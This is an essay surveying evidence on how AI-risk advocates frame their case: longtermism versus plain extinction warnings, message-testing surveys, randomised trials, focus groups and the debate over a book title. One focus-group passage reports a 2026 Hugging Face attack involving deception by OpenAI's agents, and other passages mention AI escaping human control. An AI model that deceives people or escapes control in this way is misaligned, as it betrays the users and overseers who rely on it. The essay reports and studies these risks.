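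Even if the chance of extinction is 1%, a donor needs to know the cost of reducing it before deciding what to fund. Alexander's figures imply that good charities save a life for about $4,300. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save, on average, eight million of the eight billion people alive, which would be worth about $34 billion at that rate. Effective altruists who discussed the price of such a reduction used figures from under $10 billion to $100 billion. At the lower price, preventing extinction is a better use of money even without counting future generations, but at the higher price the donor has to count them to justify the choice.

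Voters can support a law that requires safety tests without deciding whether it is the best possible use of money or time, because supporting it takes them very little effort. Alexander's and Nanda's argument is therefore stronger for public campaigns than for the donors and students they mostly had in mind.

Their argument soon led to a proposal that organisations should recruit people directly on the risks. Most of the people who ran recruitment had come in through effective altruism, so that longer route felt natural to them, but few would have designed it from scratch. It probably loses capable people who find it too philosophical or don't want to see themselves as do-gooders. The proposal's supporters still wanted to keep the old route open and shift only a moderate share of effort to direct recruitment. They also acknowledged that in 2022 they knew of relatively few people working full-time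 on AI or biological risks who had been drawn in by the plain warning alone.

That fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because recruiters had spent most of a decade promoting the philosophical route. Most recruits would have come that way even if it worked badly. A fair comparison would count both how many people each message reached and how many it recruited.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, defended the larger message in a comment under Alexander's post. He distinguished a weaker longtermism, the view that we should do much more to protect future generations, from strong longtermism, the view that this is the most important moral priority. He preferred to promote the weaker view, partly because he was more confident in it. He also thought advocates should promote their goals and not just the means they currently favour, because the best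 means may change. For example, people who cut back on meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which does little for a campaigner who wants fewer animals to suffer.

MacAskill saw several ways a warning about extinction alone could go wrong. Some people who learn how powerful AI could become may decide that the possible benefits to themselves, perhaps even digital immortality, outweigh a small risk, and push for faster development. If progress slows and the danger recedes, people who cared only about the danger may lose interest. Others may ignore bad outcomes that kill nobody, such as a future in which AI permanently locks in poor values.

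The second worry is about commitment. Someone who joined because the risk was 10% has much less reason to stay if it falls to 1%, while a longtermist would still consider 1% intolerable. A movement with broad principles can also change direction. If effective altruists had reduced their message in 2010 to "some charities are much better than others", they might have built a good movement against malaria and never taken up AI. Nanda accepted this drawback and wanted to introduce the wider principles later, once a newcomer had understood why the risks mattered.

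Some organisers of introductory courses saw newcomers balk at longtermism, while others saw them accept it easily but get stuck on the claims about AI. One defender of the longer course pointed out that Nanda's case for the AI claim takes more than a page, whereas longtermism needs only a sentence or two about how many future people there could be. But someone who accepts longtermism still has to hear why AI might kill everyone, so arguing for longtermism always adds to what a campaign about AI must explain.

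"Existential risk" is an imperfect replacement for "longtermism" because its definition also depends on humanity's long-term potential. Alexander's warning that AI might kill you and everyone you know is about imminent human extinction. An advocate who means that can say "imminent human extinction", though whether to open with it is a separate decision.

### What do people think of the labels?

Ten years after Wildeford asked for market research, he led a team at Rethink Priorities that was doing it. In 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of how people respond to effective altruism, longtermism and related ideas. Participants rated each item on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", and the researchers weighted the samples to match the population.

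The first study showed about 1,400 American adults descriptions of eight causes, each in either a moderate or a more controversial version. The moderate version for AI was about making it safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one described threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but absent for climate change and pandemics. A supporter of AI safety work might therefore lose some goodwill by also campaigning against meat, depending on how she puts it. The two versions of each cause differ in several ways at once, so the study can't show which words put people off.

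In the second study, about 2,100 Americans saw names, descriptions, or both. Longtermism got the lowest ratings in all three groups, including the two that saw its description. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well with or without an explanation. Most names got lower ratings when people saw them without a description, largely because more people gave a neutral answer.

In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together. Rethink Priorities later reported these average ratings and estimated the share of people who would rate AI safety above each other item.

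| Item | Average rating (1–7) | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

These results support Alexander and Nanda in one respect. If an advocate has to ask the British public to support either AI safety or longtermism, AI safety is the obvious choice. AI safety also ranked near the top when people said which subject they most wanted to learn more about, and longtermism again came last.

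But even longtermism scored above the midpoint of 4, so the average respondent mildly liked it. The good result for global catastrophic risk reduction suggests that breadth isn't the problem, since that label covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Perhaps people dislike "isms", or find a future "hundreds or thousands of years away" too remote. The description of catastrophic risk also named particular dangers, which the description of longtermism didn't, and this could account for part of the gap.

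More importantly, none of the three studies tested a full-worldview message, such as a warning about AI with a longtermist argument attached, against the warning alone. Someone who gives AI safety a 6 and longtermism a 4.75 might give the combination a 6 because she agrees with the warning and ignores the philosophy, or a 3 because the speaker now sounds like a cultist. Like the surveys on transhumanism, the studies measure dislike of an idea, but not whether that dislike spreads to the speaker's other claims. Each person in the British study also rated several items in a row, which encourages comparison. Someone who picks up a leaflet about the distant future usually has no leaflet about AI safety to compare it with.

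MacAskill cited earlier tests by the same organisation in which longtermism seemed to do better. Of the three most successful messages, one was about preparing for pandemics and other risks to humanity's long-term future, another about the uncomfortably high odds that a person's children or grandchildren would face some catastrophe, and the third about a good future for our children's children and their children. MacAskill took these results as a sign that the public responds about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. A reader objected, rightly it seems, that the first two messages are mostly about risk. All three also mention a near danger or somebody's grandchildren, and people may accept concern for the future in that form without liking the philosophical version.

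Advocates are not very good at guessing such results. Before publishing, Rethink Priorities opened six prediction markets, in which people bet on which of two items the public had preferred. Traders got four of the six wrong. For instance, they put a 72% chance on the British public preferring effective giving to AI safety, but the public preferred AI safety. Six questions are too few to measure anyone's judgment, and the researchers chose them after seeing the data, but the result should make organisations wary of choosing slogans by internal discussion alone.

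In two later studies, the team tested names, taglines and sentences suggested by the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the project's funding page, Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*. In both, messages that included the phrase "doing good better" consistently did worse than those without it. The phrase is also the title of MacAskill's first book, so a slogan can be popular within a movement for a decade and still put off outsiders. The team planned to compare AI with general effective altruism next. More than 80% of its projects are private commissions, so some organisations probably know more about this than they have published.

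### When would the larger message be the better choice?

Suppose a campaign can show 10,000 people either a single-concern message about AI or a full-worldview message. The numbers below are invented. "New opponents" are people who had no opinion before and now think the subject is for cranks.

| Invented result | Single-concern message | Full-worldview message |
|---|---|---|
| People who support a safety law | 3,000 | 2,200 |
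| New opponents | 100 | 500 |
| People who go into specialist work | 10 | 25 |

If the campaign wants a law, the single-concern message is clearly better, with 2,900 supporters after subtracting opponents, against 1,700 for the full-worldview message. A research institute that wants staff should prefer the full-worldview message, which produces 15 more specialists. But that message also wins 1,200 fewer net supporters, or 80 for each extra specialist. An organisation that wants both supporters and specialists should therefore use it only if one more specialist does more good than 80 supporters.

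The number of supporters given up for each additional specialist depends on how long specialists stay in the field. If MacAskill is right about commitment, those who share the wider outlook might stay twice as long. The 25 recruits would then do as much work as 50 of the others, and the number of supporters given up would fall to 30.

Ordinary surveys would mislead an organisation in this position. With 1,000 people for each message, a pollster would find 300 supporters against 220, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The same survey would include one future specialist in one group and two or three in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the pollster would have to follow people for years to identify them. Polls can therefore detect the supporters a worldview loses much more easily than the specialists it gains, and an organisation that relies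 only on polls will tend to narrow its message whether or not that suits its aims.

The campaign may be able to do both by showing everyone the short message and giving the longer one to people who ask for more. If one in 150 of the 3,000 supporters went on to specialist work after reading the longer message, the campaign would gain 20 specialists and keep nearly all of its support. Nanda suggested a similar order. This approach works less well if opponents quote the longer message to people who have seen only the short one, so the campaign should be willing to defend the longer message in public.

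### When does leaving something out become concealment?

Nobody can state every belief in every conversation. A doctor who campaigns for seat belts doesn't have to reveal her views on abortion, and an AI campaigner doesn't have to start with the far future of the universe. Rethink Priorities made a similar distinction about its own research, which it meant to help advocates express their principles clearly, not to disguise what they believe.

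The 2010 writers disagreed about how far this freedom goes. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, argued that an advocate who appears less confident than he is might as well be lying. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, the student replied that a speaker may choose what to present first, and that giving reasons before a conclusion sounds less dogmatic without misleading anyone. Each was right about a different case. Someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% can spend ten minutes on the reasons before mentioning the figure. But he would be lying if he told a reporter that the risk is "perhaps a few per cent" because it sounds more moderate.

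Leaving out part of a worldview matters most when it misleads the audience about what they are supporting. Suppose a campaigner hopes to live for centuries by merging with machines. If she asks a church group to support safety tests for new AI systems, she can leave this hope out because it has no bearing on the tests. But suppose she asks the same group to help her win a ban on superhuman AI, and they assume she wants it to be permanent. She actually wants to lift it as soon as engineers can make such machines safe, so that people can become more than human. The group may object to that future as much as to extinction. She doesn't need to explain transhumanism to them, but she should tell them that she wants the ban to be temporary.

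Arguing for a whole worldview can also hide a campaign's narrower purpose. Some effective altruists felt uneasy about inviting students to a general course on doing good when the organisers hoped and expected that many would end up working on AI. The students heard plenty of philosophy and nothing false, but the organisers didn't tell them about this aim, which might have affected whether they signed up. Recruiting openly on the basis of the risks avoids that problem. Alexander, who preferred the plain warning for most audiences, still thought that philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so.

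There are also practical reasons for this. Most of these advocates have written about their views online for years, so a journalist can find them in an afternoon. A listener who learns from the newspaper that a campaigner believes something strange will wonder what else the campaigner has left out. The campaigner loses much less by answering directly when asked: "Yes, I'd like people to live much longer. Plenty of people who want this law would hate that idea, and the law doesn't depend on it."

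Keeping quiet about some concerns can change advocates as well as audiences. One of Wildeford's critics warned that people who keep making their ideas more acceptable may lose track of what is true. If a group never mentions the future of digital minds because voters find the subject ridiculous, its newer members may come to find it ridiculous too, without having heard the arguments. An organisation can guard against this by giving its members a place to argue about everything, including what its leaflets leave out.

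## Which messages about AI risk move people in experiments?

Advocates also have to choose which danger to describe. Researchers and campaigners have tested that choice in surveys, randomised experiments and focus groups, and their results seem to conflict. People rank extinction last when they compare it with other dangers from AI, but reading about catastrophe makes them more worried about it.

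### Which dangers do people say would make them act?

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

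Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract reports that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower its score. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling. A weak line may have hurt the existential risk theme too. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than its presentation, but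 they acknowledge that they tested only a few of the messages a campaign could use.

The method also only ranks the messages, so it doesn't show whether the top one persuades many people or the bottom one persuades few. An average can also hide a minority who find a message very compelling. If 5% of respondents always chose extinction as the most compelling message and everyone else always chose it as the least, it would come last by a wide margin. But 5% of American adults is about 13 million people, far more than a protest movement needs.

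Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore do less well outside a survey.

The Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations were behind the test. Seismic had already identified jobs and children as promising themes from its June 2025 survey, so its staff were testing their own earlier conclusion.

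A British trial came closer to measuring action. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes this preregistered, randomised March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. The researchers had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

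The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably shows each harm's position relative to the others. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a much better measure than stated willingness, but the essay gives only one figure for all participants, so we can't tell whether people who had read about the environment signed more often than those who had read about extinction.

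Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, but their results had little else in common. Jobs led in America and did only moderately well in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test an environmental message, and according to the essay, the British trial didn't cover children and AI companions. A campaign therefore can't identify the single best theme from either test.

### Do people recoil from the thought of extinction?

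Trippenbach and colleagues think three features of human psychology explain the low score.

- **Avoiding death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and tend to dismiss the reminder. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would attract attention and then put people off.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People's guesses fall far short when a quantity keeps doubling, and even educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. A forecast in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems will therefore feel unrealistic.
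- **Lack of personal reference.** People engage with and remember information better when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

The evidence for these barriers comes from other subjects, such as advertising and conversations with cancer patients. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown experimentally that the barriers apply to messages about AI.

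The first barrier fits their own findings badly. Their main example of a story that caught the public's attention is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, after which searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing. That story is clearly a reminder of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about extinction, though both concern death on a huge scale. Lack of personal reference explains the pattern better, since any parent can imagine losing a child and most people know what a bomb does.

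However, information sometimes changes people's views when personal experience doesn't. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which people worked under an algorithmic boss. Neither good nor bad experiences changed their views on whether governments should use AI in policing, welfare or education. Expert commentary about AI's benefits or risks did, and the researchers could still detect the change days later. Those questions are milder than extinction, but the result gives campaigners reason to doubt that people must feel a harm themselves before they change their minds about policy.

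### What does a frightening article change?

If people dismissed reminders of death, a frightening article about AI should have little effect on them. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested this prediction for a dissertation and described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

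The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share who called the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect.

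Support for policies followed a different pattern. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised it the most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think regulation would work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Advocates for a regulator should therefore probably spend some time explaining why it would succeed, while advocates for a pause can rely more on describing the danger.

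That advice rests partly on weak evidence. In a study funded by Lightspeed Grants, Johanna found that readers who reported more fear also supported regulation more, and concluded that fear drove their support. But the experiment randomly assigned which article people read, not how afraid they felt, and an anxious person may report fear and favour regulation whatever she has read. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, which measures public awareness of these risks, noted that the study used one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also warned of having tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

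A more recent experiment found that frightening texts shift some beliefs a great deal and others hardly at all. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans they recruited online between January and May 2026. They mainly tested whether describing software in human terms, such as saying that language models "think", affects readers' answers. The wording made little or no difference on almost every question.

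Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles on catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a change than no change, was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing.

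The evidence favoured little or no change in how much people held developers responsible for harms, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The results were too uncertain to show or rule out a change in whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, the danger that worries many advocates most.

The drop in confidence in safety testing should worry any campaign for compulsory tests. If a warning convinces people that tests can't make AI safe, they may see little point in requiring them, or they may want something stricter. But this result is less reliable than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may just have been harder to answer optimistically. They repeated the question about society word for word, which makes that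 result more reliable.

The participants also read far more carefully than the public would. They were paid $16.50 each, had to pass a comprehension test, and spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task. Their experience was closer to attending the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* than to reading a leaflet. The funders were the US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government research programme, neither of which campaigns on AI risk.

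Shorter texts have had mixed results. In a 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication*, researchers randomly assigned people to read mock news articles about either the benefits of AI or the risks of developing it further. The articles strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for its development. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that short explainers raised concern and support for regulation in a pilot with 100 people, although the essay also argues that outreach is the most urgent cause in AI safety. The AI Impacts poll on short arguments about extinction found almost no change in people's views.

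### How did focus groups react to a real incident?

These texts all predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The research firm Engagious was testing messages that summer and added the attack to its script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines they like.

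Engagious concluded that one story worked with men and women of both ideologies. It runs in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident, including the deception by OpenAI's agents.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
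4. Remedies: six specific measures, which the script presents as necessary because companies don't take safety seriously enough.

The six measures would have the Department of Energy test AI systems, require reports of worrying incidents, create a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

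In July, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. They were less ready to accept that catastrophe was plausible. The first script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies building the technology, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In the August script, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers that had looked like scaremongering in July now seemed believable. The firm had expected to need present concerns to introduce the subject, but hadn't expected to need a real example of harm as well.

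This result is weak evidence that the incident made the difference. These were focus groups, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, or name a sponsor. Chance alone can produce large swings in small groups. Suppose ten conservatives took part in each round, and three found the danger plausible in July and six in August. If the script made no difference, a gap at least that big in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time.

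Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to hear one script or the other, and it changed several things between the rounds. The claim that AI was making people "dumber" hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them, so Engagious replaced it with "dehumanizing", which scored much better. It also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants in August brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the new wording may have prompted them.

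Even the main change had two parts, because the new script added an incident and removed three executives. If conservatives distrusted those men, leaving them out might have helped no matter what replaced them. News about AI also continued between the rounds, though it can't have had much direct effect on people who hadn't heard of Hugging Face.

The groups also did not test the order of the story. Engagious expected from the start that present problems should come first, and it still held that view after two rounds of groups. But it reports no comparison with a script that opened with extinction, so its conclusion about order remains an assumption.

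The participants' objections are probably the most useful part. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific measures much better than "more regulation", because they distrust bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that domestic rules wouldn't restrain China, but most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, though some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

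Participants also heard a script in favour of rapid AI development and found most of it weak. They didn't believe its promises about health, longevity and food, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This shouldn't reassure advocates much, because an industry campaign with a large budget would probably have a better script.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

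Critics of existential risk advocacy often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that technology companies benefit from this. The best test of the claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run at the University of Zurich in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

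Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

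Headlines about existential risk from AI made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, which is evidence against the idea that these headlines distract people from present harms.

In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. A modest distraction effect on this measure remains possible, but the three experiments together are evidence against it.

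In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks isn't "automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for one more hearing, or a foundation with one grant left, has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that claim would require studying budgets and committee timetables.

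Hoes and Gilardi tested whether messages about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. They did not test whether messages about immediate harms distract people from extinction, which is the worry with a campaign that opens with jobs.

### Why do the results differ?

The studies put different questions to people under different conditions.

| Study | What people compared or read | Main outcome | Random assignment to a message? |
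|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 short messages, side by side | Which message is most compelling | No, everyone compared messages |
| Social Change Lab, in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | Texts about different harms | Willingness to act, and a real petition | Yes |
| Johanna | One of three articles, or a control | Perceived risk, support for policies, intentions | Yes |
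| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines, or none | Beliefs about harms | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | Excerpts from three articles | Views before and after | Yes, but compared only with the same people's earlier views |
| Engagious | A script read to a group | Reactions during and after the script | No |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate how people rate a message from how much it changes them. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 13% after reading about extinction and 16% after reading about jobs. An experiment with a control group would correctly find that the extinction message works, while a ranking would correctly place it below the jobs message. An advocate who can print only one leaflet should still choose the one about jobs.

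Ratings also favour messages that people already agree with. Someone who fears for his job will find a sentence about job losses compelling even if it teaches him nothing. A text about extinction may seem far-fetched to him and still leave him more worried. Ranking tests therefore probably reward good framing, as defined earlier, while tests given before and after reading can also detect persuasion.

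A message can also frighten people without leading them to act. Johanna's articles clearly changed how much risk people perceived, but had only small effects on whether they intended to look for more information or talk to someone about it. Intentions are easier to produce than actions. In the climate experiment, stirring up negative emotions increased sharing on social media but appeared to reduce tree planting. No experiment on AI messages has yet reported a comparable result, so nobody knows whether frightened readers are more likely to give up their time.

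Nearly all these experiments also measured people's responses within minutes of a single exposure, whereas a campaign repeats its message for years. Repetition could make extinction sound less strange, or make people tired of hearing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings up to 2025 failed to mobilise the public, citing the low number of searches for "AI extinction". But there was no comparable country without the warnings, so concern might have been even lower if nobody had given them.

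Accounts of public concern over those years conflict. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey as evidence that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, describe such concern as steady at around 60%. Different questions may explain the gap, but neither figure can show the effect of repeated warnings.

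Timing could matter more than any of this. Every test in the table except Engagious's took place before the Hugging Face attack. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages scored poorly partly because people have never experienced anything similar. They say this is also why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could move an audience that remembered the bombing of cities. If they are right, the incidents of 2026 should have made extinction messages more effective. Showing the same 18 messages to a new sample would be a cheap way to check. If existential risk ranked higher, that would suggest the advice to avoid mentioning it was out of date, though it wouldn't show which event was responsible.

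### What would a decisive trial measure?

A trial that could settle most of these disagreements would randomly assign people to one of six versions:

- an article of the same length on an unrelated subject;
- present harms only;
- extinction only;
- present harms, then extinction;
- extinction, then present harms;
- present harms, then an account of a real incident, then extinction.

The fourth and fifth versions contain the same passages, so comparing them would isolate the effect of their order. Comparing the fourth with the sixth would show the effect of adding the incident, if the fourth includes a neutral passage to match the sixth's length. Researchers should write several texts for each version, since a single text might succeed or fail because of one sentence.

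The researchers should measure more than beliefs about the danger. They should ask people to name the most important problems facing the country before mentioning AI, and then ask about particular laws. A person moved by a message about job losses might want money for retraining but have no interest in safety tests for advanced systems. If messages about present harms raise support only for laws like retraining funds, they don't meet the needs of a campaign to prevent extinction, however many people they mobilise. After that, participants should get the chance to sign a real petition and to write to a legislator in their own words.

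The researchers should contact everyone again a month later. In the meantime, half the people shown each version could read the industry's reply, because real audiences hear more than one side. The researchers should also count the people each message pushes away, such as those who come to think the whole subject is nonsense.

Such a trial needs a large sample because few people act. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in petition signing from 25% to 30%, researchers need about 1,250 people for each version, or 7,500 in all. To detect a rise in letters to legislators from 2% to 3%, they need about 3,800 for each version, or nearly 23,000 in all. They would have to recruit more than that because some people won't answer a month later.

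Social Change Lab's funding proposal for experiments in the United States and Britain, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that rate, recruitment would cost about $62,000 for the smaller trial and $190,000 for the larger one, not counting the follow-up or the researchers' salaries.

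## Should a campaign open with extinction or begin with present harms?

Nobody has run such a trial, so campaigns choose their opening on the strength of smaller tests, their own experience and a good deal of argument. They have three main options:

- state the risk of extinction plainly from the start;
- begin with present harms and lead on to extinction;
- campaign on present harms alone, and rely on laws that also reduce the larger danger.

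The message tests mostly favour starting with present harms when a campaign first reaches the public. The best-known argument for speaking plainly about extinction is based on in-person meetings with officials and experts rather than on communication with the public.

### Why say it plainly?

Nate Soares made that case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks that if an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful, and that if she treats it as an obvious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and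 that this might start in as little as three years.

Soares considers an advocate courageous if she names what she thinks is the main problem, even if she speaks politely, invites disagreement and offers to cooperate on other matters. She falls short if she fears superintelligence but talks about terrorists and bioweapons because that sounds more respectable. She also falls short if she thinks the danger is large but argues that even a tiny chance of catastrophe deserves attention. People hear that argument about many things and have learned to ignore it.

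Advocates can speak plainly without taking an extreme position. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a commenter who doesn't believe that everyone will die suggested that advocates find the position they hold with confidence and state it without embarrassment. That position might be only that there is a real route to catastrophe and society should do more about it. The many advocates who put the chance at 10 or 20% can therefore follow this advice too.

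Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But celebrities they emailed cold seldom replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public.

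Soares disclosed all this himself in an essay that also asked readers to pre-order the book. The endorsements show that some senior people will listen seriously to the plain version, which many advocates had doubted. They can't show that it works better than a milder version, because nobody sent the same seven people a milder book.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, suggested another reason for Washington's new openness: AI had simply become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. He also thought blunt advocates were responsible for much of the progress since then.

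### Did the book's title go too far?

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their message very plainly, and it annoyed many people who share their worries. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) sorted the complaints into three: that the title exaggerates, that Yudkowsky and Soares are wildly overconfident and will damage other advocates' credibility, and that the public will hear only the most extreme and simplistic version of the argument. Raemon dismissed the first complaint, since the two men have written for years that they believe the title literally, but had some sympathy with the third. Raemon estimated a 60% chance that everyone would die if anyone built superhuman AI, and an 80% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

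Part of the disagreement is about what the title claims. In the book, "it" means an artificial superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI. The book does not confidently predict when this might happen. Someone who expects engineers to understand AI far better by the time superintelligence is built can therefore accept the title and still be hopeful.

One reader found this defence too convenient. The narrow claim is easier to defend, the reader argued, but Yudkowsky and Soares plainly want people to accept the broader claim that the present course ends in death. Raemon partly conceded the point. People who see only the cover in a shop window also won't know about the conditions.

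In online notes to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. Nobody would call the shout dishonest, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend. That seems a fair defence for people as sure as they are.

Neel Nanda, whose two-claim introduction to effective altruism appeared earlier, is much less sure. In the discussion under *The title is reasonable*, he took the book to be defending a chance of death above 98%. He thought a chance above 20% would be much easier to defend and enough to justify many of the same actions. A careful reader who finds one weak step in the argument can reject the 98% and stop reading. Nanda still thought the book would probably do more good than harm.

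At least one hostile reviewer reacted roughly as he feared. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the thesis an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. But Reason is a libertarian magazine, so its reviewer would probably have disliked a proposal to outlaw AI research under any title.

Raemon's best reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares already tried being quieter. They toned themselves down for about eight years because colleagues told them they were bad at public relations, and in that time, as they see it, OpenAI started the race they had feared. Raemon also thinks that a group demanding a complete shutdown makes a group with smaller demands look moderate.

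Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and favours gradual measures, reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He noticed that each side thinks saying what it honestly believes is also the better publicity. The moderates think caution keeps government and industry willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language. They could both be right if they have different audiences in mind, but people are good at finding practical reasons to say what they already wanted to say.

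### How would present harms lead on to extinction?

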